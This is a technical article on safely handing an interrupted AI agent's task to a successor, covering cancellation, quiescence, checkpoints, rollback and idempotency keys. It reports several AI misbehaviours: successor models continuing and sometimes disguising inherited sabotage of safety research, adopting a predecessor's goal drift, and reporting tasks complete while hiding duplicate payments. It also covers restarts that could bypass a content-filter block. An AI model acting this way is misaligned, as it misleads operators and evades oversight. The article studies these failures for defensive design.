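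| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancel results depend on whether the running tool can be interrupted, which most operators never see. Python can interrupt a tool written as an asynchronous function, which pauses whenever it waits for something, but not an ordinary blocking function on a worker thread (a separate line of execution within the program). The framework then reports the run as cancelled while the blocking function carries on and makes its payment. In LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, even asynchronous tools carried on. The OpenAI framework avoids part of the problem by refusing to attach its timeout to a tool it cannot interrupt.

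Durable execution does not solve this either. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which did not repeat completed steps when it resumed. But a blocking activity that sent no heartbeats (regular signals that it is still running) still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same activity with heartbeats stopped, because Temporal delivers cancellations through them, as described in its documentation.

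Khan also ran live models through LangGraph to test the approval pause. When a model requests several actions in the same turn, the framework pauses one for approval while another goes ahead. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with four models: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. This happened every time a model made such a combined request. Khan knew that the three tasks triggered the problem, so the overall rate of 18 percent should not be expected in ordinary use. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, models mostly acted one step at a time.

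Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program outside the framework. Before a tool does anything, it must submit the action to SoundGate with an identifier for the run and a key for the action. SoundGate blocks an action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released the same action. It holds anything that needs approval and releases the rest. With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs carried out an action that should have been stopped.

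The guarantee depends on every effect passing through the gate, so a tool that a developer forgot to connect can still act after a cancel. Khan's stronger version uses the operating system to block all network connections except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. Changes to shared files need separate rules. SoundGate cannot take back an action it has already released to an outside service.

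SoundGate uses the run identifier both to cancel work and to detect duplicates, which causes problems in failover. If the successor keeps the predecessor's identifier, cancelling the predecessor also blocks the successor, but if it gets a new one, SoundGate would no longer detect that refunds 1 to 16 had already been released. Using a lasting task identifier to detect duplicates and a separate fencing token for each takeover would solve both problems.

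### Why a successful cancel proves little

Agents also pass work to other organisations' systems, where the operator cannot install a gate. Two common protocols for this are MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to tools, and A2A (Agent2Agent), which lets agents give each other tasks.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), cancelling a request is optional and is done by sending a notification (MCP, *Cancellation*, 2026). For longer jobs, MCP's *Tasks* defines an extension with its own cancel method. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a server acknowledges this cancel request first and processes it afterwards, so the task can still complete.

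A2A is no stricter about cancellation. A copy of specification text hosted by General Intelligence Systems includes a `TaskNotCancelableError` for tasks that can't be cancelled. According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for cancelling an A2A task, the caller should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancelling. But a task that sends no updates may still send a payment, so the operator can't tell from the lack of updates whether the task has stopped.

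*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that appears complete even though work the agent started can still continue. An agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and gets a success response, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can pick it up and act on the reservation.

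None of the three signs is enough to show that the old agent's work has stopped. The response to the cancel request shows that one system accepted it, but the underlying work may still be running. The exit shows that one process has ended, but jobs it left elsewhere may continue. Revoking the token blocks new requests that use it, but a service may not check it again for work it has already accepted, and the agent may have used it to obtain other tokens. Shutting down the remote worker as well could be a mistake, because it may also be doing work that someone else has properly authorised.

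Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether one particular authority, such as the order to pay these 40 refunds, can still cause anything new. They call it quiescent once it cannot and everything it caused earlier is accounted for. In outline, their protocol works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the authority's current number and moves to the next. Nobody can issue or extend rights under the old number after that.
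2. Every service that can perform effects installs a fence and refuses later requests that rely on the old number.
3. Each service then lists the jobs, messages, tokens and reservations that depended on it. Each item must have ended, have a receipt showing that the service accepted it before the fence, or have moved to another valid authority.
4. A coordinator matches every message between services with a record that it arrived, was refused or expired.
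5. A verifier checks the evidence and gives a verdict.

Matching the messages is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have nothing pending while a message is travelling between them. Chandy and Lamport's snapshots have to record the channels for the same reason.

The verdict can be "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". "Not quiescent" requires evidence that something is still live. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Some services offer no way to query pending work, block it, make it expire or get a final receipt. Such a service looks the same from outside whether or not it is about to act, so a verifier limited to yes and no would have to guess. A timeout of any length never changes "indeterminate" to "quiescent". In the refund task, if the verdict for refund 17 is "indeterminate", the successor could leave that refund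 alone and continue with refunds that the predecessor never requested.

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly declares an authority quiescent, provided that the list of services is complete and each service reports honestly. They tested a prototype on 17 local cases with no real providers. A late action still went through after a cancel alone, or when the ledger had retired the authority but the service had no fence. The service rejected the action when the authority had been retired and the fence was in place. The tests support the design's logic but don't show that it is practical, since every outside provider would have to supply fences and receipts that the MCP and A2A cancel methods do not guarantee.

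### A crash is not an order to stop

Most supervisors are designed to restart processes that stop. This is useful after a crash, but if an operator stopped the agent because it was sending refunds to the wrong cards, an automatically started successor would keep sending them there.

Erlang, a programming language for systems that must keep running, makes programmers choose what should happen. Each process under a supervisor has a restart type:

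- **Permanent:** the supervisor restarts the process whenever it ends.
- **Transient:** the supervisor restarts it only if it ended abnormally, for example in a crash.
- **Temporary:** the supervisor never restarts it.

The refund agent would start again after finishing all 40 refunds if it were a permanent process, and would stay down after a crash if it were a temporary one. Transient seems right, but whether a transient process restarts depends on how it ended. The agent stays down after an orderly shutdown by the operator. If it has stopped responding and the operator kills it, the supervisor treats this as a crash and restarts it. Even after an orderly shutdown the agent may start again, because a supervisor that restarts will launch its configured processes.

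Temporal has the same problem. When a worker stops responding, Temporal reschedules its work, whether the worker crashed or an operator killed it. To stop the work, the operator has to cancel the task itself.

The stop therefore has to be stored durably and attached to the task, and whatever starts a successor has to check for it first. Fencing tokens can enforce the stop. The operator raises the token number to 35, has the payment service record it and gives it to no agent, so the service refuses 33 and 34. Zhu and Wang's ledger similarly advances an authority's number when that authority is retired, but nobody may use the new number without a separate grant. SoundGate can write cancellations to disk before it confirms them, and in Khan's test they survived when the gate itself was suddenly killed.

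The record of a stop should also include who ordered it and why. A manager who cancels an agent to switch to a faster model wants a successor to start immediately, while one who has noticed wrong card numbers wants nothing to run until someone has corrected them. A stop by a provider's content filter is harder to classify. A supervisor may mistake it for an ordinary failure and restart the task on another provider's model, which could bypass a justified block. The safer default is to record it as a deliberate stop and let a person decide whether the task should continue.

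## Deciding whether the saved state is fit to resume

A successor can read its predecessor's log and continue from the last entry, but whether it should depends on why the predecessor stopped. If the server lost power, the log is as reliable as it was just before the outage. But if the agent misread its instructions an hour before it stopped, the log contains an hour of work based on that mistake, and an accurate recovery restores all of it.

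### Two rules that can conflict

In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) studied whether an operating system could provide failure transparency, which means hiding failures from users without any help from programmers. Stop failures, the only kind that fail-stop processors have, leave the saved state sound. In a propagation failure, a bug puts the program into a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the program keeps running for a while and may spread bad data to other processes or onto disk.

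Their test of a consistent recovery is close to the classical guarantee, described by Elnozahy and colleagues, that the user sees only what a run without failures could have produced. A program fails the test if it flips a coin, prints "heads", crashes, restarts from before the flip and prints "tails". The test allows repeats of earlier output, which is reasonable for text on a screen but not for refunds, because a repeated refund pays the customer twice.

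Under the Save-work rule, which generalises the output-commit requirement, a program must save the result of every unpredictable event before it shows or saves anything that depends on that result. Lowell and colleagues proved that following the rule is enough for consistent recovery from stop failures and, under mild assumptions, necessary. With fast, crash-proof memory, the best method of following it slowed their test programs by at most 12 percent.

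Propagation failures need a second rule, Lose-work, which forbids saving at any point from which a restart could lead inescapably back to the crash. Some unpredictable events, such as the order in which messages arrive, may turn out differently the second time. The paper's term for these is "transient". Others are "fixed", such as what a user types or whether the disk is full, and a recovery can't count on them changing. To find the forbidden points, start at the crash and work backwards:

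1. Colour the crash.
2. Colour a step if every step that can follow it has a colour.
3. Colour a step if at least one coloured step that can follow it is a fixed unpredictable event.

The coloured steps form the dangerous path. Recovery without application-specific help is guaranteed to be possible only if the program never saves on this path. The last transient event that could have steered the program away from the crash matters much more than the location of the bug.

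In the diagram below, A is such an event, B is the moment the buggy code runs, C is a visible output and D is the crash.

```
               A-----------B-----------C-----------D
must save:     |<-- at least once ---->|
must not save: |<------------ anywhere ----------->|
```

No program can satisfy both Save-work and Lose-work here. Save-work requires a save between A and C, so that the output at C is based on a recorded result, but Lose-work forbids any save between A and D.

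Lowell and colleagues inserted programming errors into a text editor, nvi, and a database, postgres, and collected about 50 crashes for each of seven types of error. In 37 percent of the editor's crashes and 33 percent of the database's, the program had saved its state after the error took effect. Those runs crashed again on recovery, and the others recovered. The rates varied widely by type of error, from 4 and 6 percent after a missing initialisation to 83 and 92 percent after a flipped bit in the heap, the program's long-lived working memory.

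These figures cover only the stretch from B to D. Many bugs don't depend on a transient event, so their dangerous path begins at the start of the program. Earlier studies of three large software packages found that only 5 to 15 percent of reported bugs depended on such an event. If at most 65 percent of those are recoverable, generic recovery can work for at most about 10 percent of application crashes (0.65 × 15). The researchers called it "somewhat questionable" to apply bug statistics from one set of programs to another, so it is a rough estimate that generic recovery fails for the other 90 percent.

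Faults in the operating system were much less harmful. After 350 induced crashes for each program, the editor failed to recover in 15 percent of cases and the database in 3 percent. Many of these faults halted the machine before they affected the program's own data.

### What this means for an agent

The crash in the refund task is a stop failure, so the agent's history is incomplete but not wrong. Suppose instead that a customer claimed in an email about refund 9 that refunds of up to $400 no longer needed approval, and the agent believed it. The checkpoint after refund 10 and every later one would then contain the false rule.

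An agent has an advantage over a conventional program because most of its unpredictable events are model outputs, which are transient and may differ on a second attempt. But a takeover also needs a log of those outputs, and replaying the log reproduces them. Lowell and colleagues noted this effect in systems that log every unpredictable event, which recover perfectly from stop failures but not at all from propagation failures. An agent's harness can avoid the problem by keeping the whole log as evidence but starting the successor from an earlier entry, or without the log.

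Agents are also at a disadvantage because the theory assumes that a faulty program crashes before it shows the user anything wrong. Even in the experiments, 7 to 9 percent of runs produced wrong output without crashing. An agent can send wrong refunds all afternoon without an error message. For agents, the dangerous path therefore usually ends in a broken rule that somebody has to notice, rather than in a crash.

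Two of the paper's remedies also apply well to agents. The first is to check for errors often, particularly just before each save. A harness could check that its ledger matches the payment receipts and that every refund above $200 has an approval on file, and stop the agent if either check fails. The second is to save less of the state and recompute the rest from an earlier state that is more likely to be sound.

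### A successor that inherits a drifting history

Ordinary checks can catch a refund that lacks an approval, but they are less likely to catch goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned objective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when another model takes over from an agent that has drifted.

In their simulation, an agent manages a fictional hedge fund. The operator instructs it to maximise profit in the system prompt (the standing text at the top of the context). Emails and news items push it towards stocks in companies with low emissions, and it cannot serve both goals. If *S* is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that don't, and *T* the total budget, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*T*. It ranges from 0, when the whole budget is in stocks that fit the goal, to 1, when it is all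 in stocks that don't.

On their own, the newer models barely drifted in 30 steps, while the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of one drifting GPT-4o-mini run and had each continue it for ten steps, ten times. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

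In a harder version, the weaker model was supposed to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. The successor took over ten steps after the switch was due. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and put each new budget into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks the predecessor had left them. A predecessor's error can therefore persist in what it leaves behind, even when the successor's reasoning is sound.

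Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An operator who corrects the instructions but keeps the old transcript may therefore not change the agent's behavior.

A separate test of whether models follow the system prompt over a contradicting user message did not predict which models would resist drift. Qwen3-235B did well on that test but poorly in takeovers. Operators therefore need to test takeovers directly.

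The effect depends on the task. In a second simulation, in which models ranked emergency patients for treatment, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after the equivalent takeover from a drifting run. The researchers suspect the simpler choices made recovery easier. Both simulations offer two clear-cut goals, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) claims progress on a related weakness. It says that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that the new model keeps to that request better. This claim covers an agent continuing its own task, not taking over another's.

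A saved task history can also contain sabotage, which is worse than drift. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testing whether four Claude models would expose or continue sabotage begun by an earlier agent. The models were given a task history in which that agent had begun to sabotage safety research. None of the four began any sabotage unprompted, but three continued it in a small share of cases when given this history, and one never did. Claude Mythos Preview continued it more often than the two older models and more often disguised what it was doing. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a similar finding in Anthropic's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model.

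AISI cites one model inheriting another's work as a reason for the test, but urges caution about the results because the models, when asked, could tell its scenarios from real use. Newer models aren't always more resistant. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to prefills, which are text placed in a model's context as if the model had written it.

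### When later work depends on what a rollback discards

When a transcript becomes unsound partway through, the successor can return to a checkpoint from before that point, but this can fail if later steps have already used the work that the rollback discards.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the second picks a time and sends the invitations. The first subtask then turns out to have used out-of-date calendar data. The software can restore and rerun that subtask, but the invitations have already gone out and may name a time that no correct run would propose.

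DART is a recovery system that decides whether such a local restore is valid. It considers only restore points whose type people have reviewed in advance, and a point has to pass four tests:

- The system can tell exactly which part of the task failed.
- That part had produced a complete result to hand over.
- Restarting there repeats nothing outside that part.
- The rules on effects permit going back past that point.

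DART can also use the point where the failed part began. It then restores the most recent checkpoint that doesn't undo anything a finished later step relies on. If no checkpoint qualifies, it reruns the whole task.

The researchers compared DART with a recovery program they had built on LangGraph's checkpoint features. Their success rates differed when an agent was filling in a scheduling form and later work had already been committed when the failure occurred. In those cases, LangGraph's restore failed every time, while DART always succeeded and repeated one action, compared with a median of 25.5 for a complete rerun. In the three other comparisons, both succeeded and the LangGraph version was faster.

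In a further test, the researchers requested a rollback of a step whose result two later, finished steps had used. DART blocked the rollback. With its dependency check switched off, it allowed the rollback and invalidated both later steps, as did the LangGraph-style restore. Across 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and an audit found no mistakes in either group. The audit applied rules the researchers had fixed beforehand and had no independent reviewers.

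DART acts only on failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error or a timeout, so by itself it would not detect a drifting agent. Its last resort, rerunning the whole task, is safe only when repeating the task's effects does no harm, although Yang and colleagues describe it as always safe. Rerunning the refund task would pay 16 customers twice.

### Finishing the remainder

A successor can instead keep the confirmed effects and plan only the work that remains. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Do Not Restart*, using tasks that a cheap model starts and a stronger one finishes. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model has paid the invoice but hasn't sent the receipt. A successor that starts again would pay twice, while one that sees the payment and reports success would leave the receipt unsent.

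Their method has three stages:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the system writes a contract from the original request, the history so far and the receipts. The contract lists what is fixed and what is still owed, and the successor can't change it.
2. The successor submits a plan for the entire remainder without changing anything real.
3. The system rejects the plan if it omits an obligation or repeats a completed effect. If the plan passes, the system carries it out and counts an obligation as met only when a real receipt confirms it.

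Checking the whole plan matters because a check on individual actions can block a bad payment but cannot notice a missing one.

The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5, averaged over five sets of tool-using tasks, except for costs, which are totals for all five. The takeover rows include tasks that never needed a handover.

| Who does the work | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
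| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 58.5% | $19 |
| GPT-5.5 alone, from the beginning | 69.6% | $108 |
| GPT-5.5 takes over directly | 58.9% | $69 |
| GPT-5.5 takes over with the contract | 62.1% | $47 |
| The same, and plans the whole remainder | 65.4% | $45 |
| The same, and the system checks the plan before any change | 70.8% | $39 |

Direct takeover solved barely more tasks than the weaker model alone, at more than three times the cost. With the full method, the stronger model did about as well as when it handled every task from the beginning. But the title's advice needs qualifying, because GPT-5.5 working alone started each task with nothing done. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent restarts a task after a half-finished attempt has already changed things.

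The contract's accuracy also depends on the records behind it. In an audit, it captured 62 of 68 required changes. The six it missed were updates that the request implied but did not name, and two of them led to false reports of success. In the refund task, refund 17 has no receipt, so a contract written straight after the crash could list it as still owed. Deng and colleagues also have the successor preserve earlier choices without reconsidering whether they were good, which is suitable if the predecessor was merely cheap or slow, but not if it had been misled.

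### Choosing how much to keep

The successor should not decide alone whether to resume from the saved state, because reading the transcript exposes the successor to any problems in it. Much of the decision can be based on the harness's records, such as how the predecessor ended and whether its last saves passed their checks. For the rest, a person or a separate model can read the transcript as evidence about another agent's work. There are four options, each keeping less of the predecessor's work than the one before.

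Resuming in full suits a killed process or a lost machine, provided the checks find nothing wrong. It preserves everything people said mid-task and the reasons behind unfinished items. In KC and Budathoki's coding experiments, successors with the complete trace needed the fewest steps. The risk is that the successor also inherits any unnoticed errors. Resuming in full is the right choice for the refund task as it actually failed, with refund 17 set aside until someone knows what happened to it.

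An earlier checkpoint is better when someone can say when the error entered. The checkpoint must predate the cause of the error, not just the first bad payment. With the false email about refund 9, the checkpoint after refund 10 is too late. The rollback must also pass DART's dependency test, and it should cover only the conversation. The records of payments made and approvals used must stay current, and any genuine instruction given after the checkpoint must be added back to the conversation.

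Starting afresh makes sense when nobody can tell when an error began, or when the error runs through the whole transcript, as gradual drift does. The successor receives the original instructions and a verified list of effects, but none of the old conversation. Menon and colleagues' results support this, since the newer models mostly kept to their goal until they were given a history that contained drift. However, the successor has to rediscover what its predecessor had learned, and it loses anything that existed only in the conversation, such as the reason for the hold on refund 23. A fresh start also doesn't repair the predecessor's effects. If the predecessor overpaid six customers, somebody still has to decide whether to ask for the money back.

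A person should make that kind of decision and handle any case in which the effects of the agent's actions remain unknown, the instructions conflict or someone stopped the agent on purpose. A person can phone the bank or ask the manager what an approval was meant to cover. People are slow, though, and need a short account of the problem rather than a transcript of several hundred pages.

Repeated failure is a reason to move down this order. If a second successor fails at the same point as the first, the cause is probably in the task or the saved record, so another identical attempt is unlikely to help. Some bugs in Lowell and colleagues' study were similar in that no retry could avoid them.

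### When the successor is a different model

Changing the model is one way to make the next attempt different, and it may be unavoidable if a provider has an outage. Deng and colleagues found that their method worked between models from different companies. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna handed over to Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, the results came within half a point of the stronger model working alone. When Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to GPT-5.6 Sol, the results fell five points short, which the researchers attributed to the quality of Haiku's work.

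A new model may also refuse different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two sets of safeguards. Fable blocks some biology and cybersecurity work that Mythos allows for vetted users, so even a successor with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may stop where its predecessor continued. In tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. If the refund transcript contains the line "the manager has approved this", Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 may treat it differently.

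A stricter successor may abandon a task halfway, which is at least visible. It is harder to notice when a more permissive successor takes an action its predecessor refused. Suppose the predecessor declined to pay refund 31 because the request looked forged. A bare list of unpaid refunds omits that reason, just as it omits the hold on refund 23, so the successor may pay the refund. The harness should therefore record each refusal and its reason as a pending condition on that action, and keep the condition in force until someone with the authority to clear it does so.

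## Finding out which actions already took effect

Refund 17 is still unresolved. The predecessor's log contains a request to pay $120 but no reply. Either someone has to find out whether the payment went through, or the successor needs a way to resend the request without risking a second payment.

### What a missing reply leaves open

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Pat Helland gives sweeping the floor as an example in ACM Queue (2012). He says that withdrawing a billion dollars is not idempotent, but becomes so if the request has a name, such as "withdrawal XYZ", that lets the bank recognise a repeat and skip it.

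Engineers distinguish three guarantees about how often a request takes effect. Under at-most-once, the request may get lost but never takes effect twice. Under at-least-once, the sender repeats it until a reply arrives, so it may take effect several times. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* describes a system of this kind, which relies on the procedures being idempotent. A refund should take effect exactly once, which no network can guarantee alone. According to Helland, a message transport guarantees only delivery "zero or more times". To get an exactly-once effect, the sender has to keep repeating the request and the receiver has to ignore the repeats.

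*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes an early system that lets a program call a procedure on another machine almost as if it were local. If the call returns, the procedure ran exactly once. If the call ends in a communication failure, the procedure ran once or not at all, and the caller can't tell which. Every call carries the identity of the calling machine and process, plus a number that rises with each call. The receiving machine stores the last number from each caller and discards any call whose number is not higher.

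This removes duplicates only while the caller stays up. When a calling machine restarts, it takes a new identifier so that the receiver won't discard its new calls as old ones. But if the restarted program repeats a call it had left unfinished, the receiver treats that as new too. The same happens when a successor agent repeats a call its predecessor left unfinished.

The missing reply for refund 17 has at least four possible explanations. The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have paid, but its reply was lost. The request may still be queued and lead to a payment a minute from now. Or the network may have delivered the request twice, in which case the customer already has $240.

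An error message can be just as uninformative about whether an action took effect. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, advises developers to treat the outcome of a request that returned a 500 error (a general server failure) as unknown, because the operation may have gone through anyway.

### How agents handle lost and late requests

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures what agents do in this situation. The study uses LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks are ordinary office work, such as billing three customers and then notifying the finance team. Partway through a task, LIMBO applies one of twelve faults to a particular request.

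Several faults come in pairs that look identical to the agent. For example, a request that times out may or may not have taken effect. Other faults make a request take effect long after the timeout, deliver it twice, or carry out only the first half of a batch. The rest are plain errors, such as a rate limit, that make clear the request had no effect.

Li ran nine models from five providers in a minimal harness, and some of them also in three production harnesses, for a total of 25,930 episodes. A program graded each episode against a ledger of every effect, including those the agent later reversed. Agents could look things up, wait, or ask a simulated operator who knew the truth and answered after 15 minutes. Each task ended with a request to do everything exactly once.

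The table gives the share of episodes in which an action happened more often than it should have. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Request took effect, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Request took effect, service returned a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| Request took effect 90 seconds after sending | 56% | 70–71% |
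| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the strong models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. This check works when the effect is already visible but fails when the request is still on its way. In 297 of the episodes with late requests, the agent resent the request within a minute, and 69 percent of those episodes produced a duplicate.

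Agents that waited longer before resending did even worse, and all 123 that waited at least a minute caused a duplicate. Almost all of them were using services whose listings update late, and they had waited for the documented delay, counted from the error. In the email service, a message that went out after 90 seconds could take two more minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so an agent that checked two minutes after the error could still find nothing. When agents never resent the request, the action almost always took effect exactly once.

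The models differed a good deal on late requests. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25 percent of these episodes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68 percent. In one logged case, Astra asked the operator instead of guessing. When the network delivered a request twice, all the models did about equally badly, because the agent received an ordinary success message that gave no sign of the duplicate.

Offering a lookup sometimes led to more duplicated actions. The strong models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of non-repeatable actions when a service offered a lookup, and 13 percent when it offered none. They usually asked the operator when they had no lookup, but otherwise relied on the lookup's answer, even though it could not include late requests.

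Agents rarely reported the duplicates. Of the 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that produced a duplicate, the agent declared the task completed in 90 percent, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain. A successor that inherits such a report has no reason to look for a second payment. It should therefore get the list of completed payments from the payment service's records and treat the predecessor's report as unverified.

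LIMBO's services are simulated, and its agents were recovering from their own failed requests and could still see the error message. A successor may know less. Li's figures also come from tasks that explicitly asked for exactly-once behaviour. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58 to 71 percent on late requests.

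### Why checking first cannot always work

Li proves that better reasoning would not solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀, then either never takes effect or takes effect after a further delay *δ*. Let *λ* be the time an effect takes to appear in a lookup.

Any recovery method that is certain to finish the task within time *T* if the request was lost must cause a duplicate when the request is late enough. If the request was lost, the method has to send it again by *t*₀ + *T* at the latest. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent can't observe any difference between the two worlds before *t*₀ + *T*, so it will send the request again in the second world as well, and the original will go through afterwards.

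There are two ways around this. The agent can stop and ask a person, since the proof covers only methods that always finish by themselves. Or, if it knows a limit Δ on how late a request can be, it can wait for Δ + *λ* before it looks.

Few services document a maximum delay. With Li's fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that assumed a maximum of 120 seconds achieved exactly-once results in 99 percent of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a harness that assumed a maximum of one hour achieved them in only 84 percent, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

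### Why a reused key works

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service carries out the request at most once. Adding a key to "pay $120" makes it a request for one specific payment, like Helland's "withdrawal XYZ".

Li's second proof assumes that a service never acts on the same key twice, answers a repeated request with the original result, and continues an interrupted batch from where it stopped. The agent sends the request with the same key until it gets a reply, so at least one copy takes effect. At most one does, because every copy carries that key, including a late original and any duplicates the network delivers. The agent therefore doesn't need to find out which history was the true one.

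To test this, Li changed the services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. The four models tested attached keys in 98 percent of the episodes with faults. The duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent overall, from 61 to 9 percent for late requests, and from 74 to 7 percent for requests delivered twice.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted or changed the key. Agents resent 432 late requests with the original key, and none led to a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of these led to a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, and both led to a duplicate.

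### A restored agent makes up a new key

In LIMBO, the agent rarely invented a new key because it could usually still see the old one. An agent restored from a checkpoint can't see a key it made after that checkpoint. This is why all 10 restored agents paid a second time under a new reference number in the bank-transfer test by Zheng and colleagues, who call this failure Action Replay.

The recipient can also cause the failure on purpose. In their example, the recipient runs the service whose malformed reply crashes the agent, and can time that reply to follow the payment. The recipient can repeat this, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number.

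Such a small simulated test is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but related failures do seem to occur. Zheng and colleagues found user reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems for all 12 agent frameworks they examined, including repeated card charges in the automation tool n8n and emails sent twice in CrewAI. None of the 12 guaranteed exactly-once tool calls.

The proposed defence, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. It ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and compares those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient. ACRFence then applies a replay-or-fork rule. If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without carrying out the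 action again. If the meaning differs, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

Zheng and colleagues have not built this defence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled. In the refund task, it might treat two separate refunds of $120 to one customer as a single refund. The model would also have no recorded response to return for refund 17. The rule is most useful where nobody can attach a reliable key.

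### Letting the harness make the key

The harness can avoid both problems by generating the key itself, using a method that lets any successor's harness produce the same key. Mraz and colleagues propose deriving keys from a task identifier. Li similarly recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action and replace any key the model supplies.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a rounded timestamp. This works for an agent that retries its own call soon afterwards, but a successor would produce a different key if it had its own identifier, started later or worded the payment note differently.

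For a takeover, the key should depend only on the task and the step, for example "June refunds, refund 17". The 17 has to be the refund's position on the original list. If it meant the seventeenth payment the agent made, a successor that worked through the list in a different order would attach refund 17's key to another customer's payment.

The harness then handles each refund as follows:

1. It computes the key from the task and the refund number.
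2. It writes the key and the complete request to the log.
3. It sends the request.
4. It writes the reply to the log.

If the process dies between steps 2 and 3, no payment has been made, but if it dies between steps 3 and 4, one may have been. The log looks the same in both cases, and in both the successor's harness resends the stored request with the stored key.

The successor agent should resend the stored request word for word rather than let the model write a new one. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the service compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ. Stripe's error guidance also recommends saving the idempotency key when a program may have to retry after a restart.

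The table shows what happens to refunds 11 to 17 when a successor takes over. In the first three rows, the successor has only the checkpoint made after refund 10. Each refund in the example is a separate payment to a customer's card. A service that can only reverse an entire charge might on its own refuse the second attempt, as LIMBO's billing service does.

| Setup | Refunds 11 to 16 ($800) | Refund 17 ($120) | Overpaid |
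|---|---|---|---|
| No keys | Paid again | Paid once or twice | $800 or $920 |
| The model makes up new keys | Paid again | Paid once or twice | $800 or $920 |
| The harness derives keys from task and refund number | Service returns the earlier results | Paid once | Nothing |
| Derived keys and a complete log | Replayed from the log, with no new requests | Paid once | Nothing |

In the third row, a new model may still word a payment note differently from its predecessor. The payment service would then return an error that someone would have to resolve, but no money would move. In the last row, only refund 17 goes out again. Once its reply arrives, the total is $2,020 and 23 refunds remain.

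Many software libraries automatically retry failed requests before the model receives an error. When Li added such retries without keys, the share of episodes with faults that had exactly-once results fell from 72 to 50 percent. An engineer who builds a successor's harness should check that no underlying library retries requests without keys.

### Keys that expire

Li's proof assumes that the service remembers a key for as long as anyone might use it. Real services forget:

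| Service | How long it remembers a key |
|---|---|
| Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* (billing) | 30 minutes |
| Stripe, older interface | At least 24 hours |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours |
| Stripe, newer interface | 30 days |

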